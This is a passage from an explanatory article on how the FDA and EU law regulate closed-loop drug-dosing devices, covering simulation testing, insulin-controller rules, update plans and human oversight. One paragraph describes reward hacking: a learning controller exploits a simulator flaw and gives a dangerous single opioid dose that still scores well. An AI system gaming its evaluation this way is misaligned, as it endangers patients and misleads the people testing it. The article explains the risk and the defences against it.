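When a loop can't continue, it switches to a fallback mode, such as a preset rate. The display should then show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how their vital signs have changed. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any drug given by hand, because the controller would otherwise leave that drug out when it calculates the next dose. After 20 minutes without sensor data, for example, the Omnipod 5 insulin system gives no more than the preprogrammed background insulin, according to a copy of an FDA file published by Innolitics.

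FDA reserves animal studies for questions that calculations, bench tests and clinical studies can't answer. For example, researchers could give an anesthetized animal a dose too dangerous to give a patient, to see whether a pump's automatic stop works. The manufacturer has to justify the choice of animal and account for how the animal's response differs from a person's.

FDA's advice covers human-factors testing, which examines how people use a device. If the label tells a nurse to recognize an unsafe condition and step in, FDA wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. Simulated wards may not be realistic enough for these tests because mistakes caused by automation are hard to predict, so FDA suggests testing some devices in real use. It also suggests that trainees experience automation failures and their own complacency during practice.

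The label should describe the conditions under which the manufacturer tested the device, the limits on its doses, what triggers each fallback mode and what the user must do then. A hospital can then check whether its own patients resemble those in the tests.

The guidance leaves two large gaps. It makes no specific recommendations on clinical trials, including how many patients they need, because the devices differ so much. For machine learning, FDA asks for a description of the model and its training, and for evidence that the data represent the intended patients, but leaves the test plan to private discussion with the agency.

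A broader document may fill part of the second gap. In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Michelle Tarver, who directs FDA's device center, has said that the center plans to issue a final version (MedTech Dive), but FDA put the final version on its lower-priority B-list of planned guidance. In February 2026 Covington wrote that anyone hoping for more comprehensive AI policies from the agency would have to keep waiting.

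### Testing on simulated patients

A simulated patient is a set of equations that predicts how a body responds to a drug. Testers can create a virtual population by varying the numbers in the equations, such as weight, sensitivity to the drug and how fast the body clears it, and then run the controller on each simulated patient. They can make a sensor fail at the worst moment and repeat the test with a different patient. A computer could simulate 3,000 operations in an afternoon, when a hospital might need years to observe that many.

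FDA accepts simulation as a supplement to animal and clinical studies, and sometimes as an alternative, if the manufacturer shows that the model is credible for that purpose. The evidence should include a comparison with data that the developers didn't use to build the model. If that data came from animals, the manufacturer should also assess whether the model applies to people.

Simulation is better at revealing that a controller is dangerous than at proving it safe. If the controller overdoses even one plausible virtual patient, engineers have a good reason to change it, but if it treats 3,000 without an overdose, they have ruled out a high failure rate only for the situations that the simulation's equations describe. Simulating more patients won't reveal a mistake in those equations, because every virtual patient shares it.

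This problem is worse for a controller that learns in the simulator, because training can favor doses that exploit the mistake, a form of reward hacking. Suppose a simulator uses only the total hourly dose to calculate how much a short-acting opioid slows breathing. An engineer might write a rule that gives one unit every ten minutes. A learning algorithm could find that giving all six units at once relieves pain sooner without slowing the simulated patient's breathing any further.

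In a real patient, if the amount of drug in the body halves every five minutes, it would peak at about 1.3 units with the spaced doses and 6 units with the single dose. The learned policy would get the better test score but could stop the patient's breathing.

A second simulator, built by different people using different data, could expose the problem if it doesn't contain the same mistake. FDA expects that the model used to design a controller will generally differ from the one used to evaluate it. The design model may include only the basic response to the drug, while the evaluation model covers more of the body and more clinical events. Testers should also look at the doses, because an experienced anesthesiologist would question six units at once regardless of the score.

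Manufacturers can also connect a simulated patient to the real pump and sensor, an arrangement called hardware-in-the-loop testing. This can reveal faults that a purely virtual test would miss, such as a pump that starts slowly or can't deliver the rate the controller commands. The test equipment adds its own delays and errors, so FDA asks manufacturers to measure these and account for them in the results.

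### Binding rules for insulin controllers

Some closed loops must also meet special controls, which are legal requirements for one type of device. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets them out for software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump. "Interoperable" means the software is designed to work with separate sensors and pumps, which may come from other companies.

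US law automatically puts a new type of device in class III, the strictest. In July 2019 Tandem asked FDA to classify Control-IQ, and that December the agency moved this type of software to class II, subject to special controls. Later manufacturers can use a simpler route, called 510(k), by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

| Problem | What the manufacturer must do |
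|---|---|
| An unsuitable sensor or pump | Connect only to types that FDA has cleared for this use, unless the agency accepts an alternative |
| Lost contact between the parts | Show that treatment stays safe during the interruption and when contact returns |
| Mistakes by users | Study whether the intended users can operate the device safely, and provide a training plan |
| A different effect in children | Advise against use in children on the label, except where evidence shows it is safe |
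| No way to trace a wrong dose | Store commands, confirmations, faults, alarms and losses of contact |
| Confusion over which company is responsible | Agree on a plan for who investigates complaints and reports injuries |

The manufacturer must provide clinical data that represent the people who will use the device, and the FDA can require the manufacturer to collect more data after the device goes on sale to look for rare harms. The label must describe how often severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study.

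These rules list the problems but set very few numerical requirements. They specify no minimum trial size or maximum rate of dangerously low blood sugar, and the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA" appears throughout. FDA can therefore require more evidence for a riskier product, but an outsider can't tell from the rules how much is enough. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets out separate special controls for glucose sensors.

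Authorized systems can still deliver wrong doses. When the FDA authorized Control-IQ, it warned that incorrect calculations and delays in insulin delivery "can still occur", MobiHealthNews reported.

The first closed-loop system for delivering opioids would be in class III by default, because the US market has no similar device to compare it with. If FDA then moved it to class II, as it did with Control-IQ, later manufacturers could use it as their comparison.

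### Updates and controllers that keep learning

Even a frozen, or "locked", algorithm may need a new version after sale. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the FDA. Manufacturers of AI-enabled devices can often improve a model by retraining it on more data, and they found the submission process slow.

In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if FDA authorizes the plan, it can make those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts: the specific changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The August 2025 edition keeps this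 structure. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes which changes still need a new application.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain intensive-care software to give fewer false alarms. The new version may detect slightly fewer emergencies than the original, within a margin set in advance. Comparing every update with the original, instead of with the previous version, keeps small losses in detection from adding up.

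The manufacturer has to follow the plan closely. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its plan. The company needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the change itself. None of FDA's six examples involves a device that doses or otherwise treats a patient automatically. The ventilator software comes closest, but a clinician enters its recommendations by hand.

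The guidance also covers software that updates itself without human review. FDA says it will consider plans for such software and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on the automatic changes. The changes may differ from one patient to another.

For a dosing controller, that would be a large step. Suppose 100,000 people wear pumps that retrain every night on their own data. After a week there could be 700,000 versions, each used by one person for one day. A trial of the original version would provide little evidence about a version that had changed greatly, which is another reason to limit the total change as well as the size of each update.

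Each new version would also need an automatic test before it gave any insulin. The device could run it on simulated patients and on the wearer's past readings, compare its doses with those of the approved version, and reject it if they differed too much. The device would also have to record which version gave each dose so that an investigator could reproduce an error. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan to return devices to an earlier version.

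### Human oversight in European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies closed-loop systems more strictly than US law does. It puts devices that treat patients based on diagnostic measurements the devices themselves take in class III, the highest class, and lists closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples. A notified body, an independent organization that governments authorize to assess devices, must review these devices before sale.

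The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including AI in medical devices that need this outside review. The Act probably doesn't cover every closed loop, because its introduction excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. That seems to describe the Lille remifentanil loop and a simple PID controller, but a neural network that chooses doses would be covered.

Article 14 of the Act requires designers to make high-risk AI systems that people can oversee. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

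A device that acts within seconds, such as a defibrillator, is too fast for someone to realistically approve each action, so human oversight would have to come earlier, when a clinician chooses the patient and sets the limits, and later, when someone reviews the record and changes the settings. With slower devices, a person can also step in during treatment, but only if the alarm leaves them enough time.

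The stop button is also harder to design than it sounds, because the safe state depends on the drug. On an insulin pump, the button may have to turn off the automation but leave the background insulin running.

These duties don't apply yet because the EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in regulated products, which included medical devices under the original Act. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, so that most of the high-risk duties would apply to them only through device law. Manufacturers have complained about having to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. But the move could remove a direct legal duty to oversee learned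 controllers unless device law supplied an equivalent.

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so device law covers closed-loop systems there. Regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to look actively for problems after sale and to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days.

### Finding faults after sale

Trials are too small to find rare faults, so regulators depend on monitoring after sale. US manufacturers must tell FDA when they learn that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. If FDA or the manufacturer finds a fault, the company may recall the product. Despite the name, a recall can be a software fix or a letter with new instructions, and patients may keep the device.

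As with the insulin recalls, injury reports can reveal a fault but can't measure how common it is. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = users × injury rate × share of injuries that someone reports

Counts of injury reports alone can't reliably show which of two pumps is more dangerous, because nobody knows what share of injuries is reported for a real pump. For example, if two pumps each have 100,000 users, pump A might have 50 reports and pump B 100. If people report 10% of the injuries with pump A and 50% of those with pump B, the true totals are 500 and 200, so pump A is two and a half times as dangerous despite having half as many reports.

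Device logs solve part of this problem because they can show how many hours people used a pump and how often it stopped, whether or not anyone complained. The special controls require insulin controllers to store the information an investigator would need. If a pump detected a blockage at 1:00 a.m. and the user acknowledged the alarm at 6:30, the log would show five and a half hours without insulin.

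The same log wouldn't show whether the tube was really blocked or whether the user became ill, so investigators have to combine logs with medical records to learn about harm. FDA recommends that the label state who has access to the logs.

### Are the rules too slow or too lax?

Developers can fairly complain that the rules lag behind the technology. FDA took 21 months to finalize its draft guidance on closed loops, and the final version still left out advice on testing learned controllers. A small company has to design an expensive study without knowing what the agency will accept. Private discussions with FDA help that company, but other developers can't learn from them.

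The delay seems less serious for engineered insulin controllers, where the requirements are clearer. FDA cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm in December 2025, 176 days after receiving the application (FDA (2025)). It cleared a Medtronic algorithm that acts on predicted low glucose 74 days after the date on the application, according to FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026). These cases suggest that detailed rules can speed up a review, but two cases are too few to show the typical wait.

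Eglovitch (2022), in *Device companies urge FDA to refine guidance on PCLC devices*, reports that manufacturers asked FDA to cover non-invasive devices in its guidance on closed loops, cite more standards and give more examples of sensor risks. FDA added examples of devices and risks to the final version, as Al-Faruque (2023) noted in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*.

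The opposite criticism is that devices reach patients on too little evidence. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer has to show that a new controller is equivalent to an older one, and a series of small differences could add up to a very different product. Much of the advice is optional, and injury reports reveal a fault only after it has hurt someone. The false blockage alarms in Tandem's insulin pumps, for example, became clear only when the pumps were in widespread use.

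FDA's special controls for insulin loops require clinical data, so showing equivalence to an older device isn't enough on its own. When a manufacturer compares its product with an older device that has a change control plan, it must use the version FDA reviewed, without later updates. But neither rule would reliably catch a fault that affects one user in 10,000, and requiring trials large enough to find such a fault would delay useful insulin loops for years.

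Releasing a device or update in stages would limit the harm without such a trial. Suppose a faulty update injures one user in 10,000 each month. If the manufacturer sent it to 300,000 people at once, about 30 would be injured in the first month. A first stage of 1,000 people would have only a 10% chance of injuring anyone, so it would probably not reveal the fault. A second stage of 30,000 would injure about three people, with a 95% chance of at least one injury. Someone would still have to report that injury and recognize that the update caused it.
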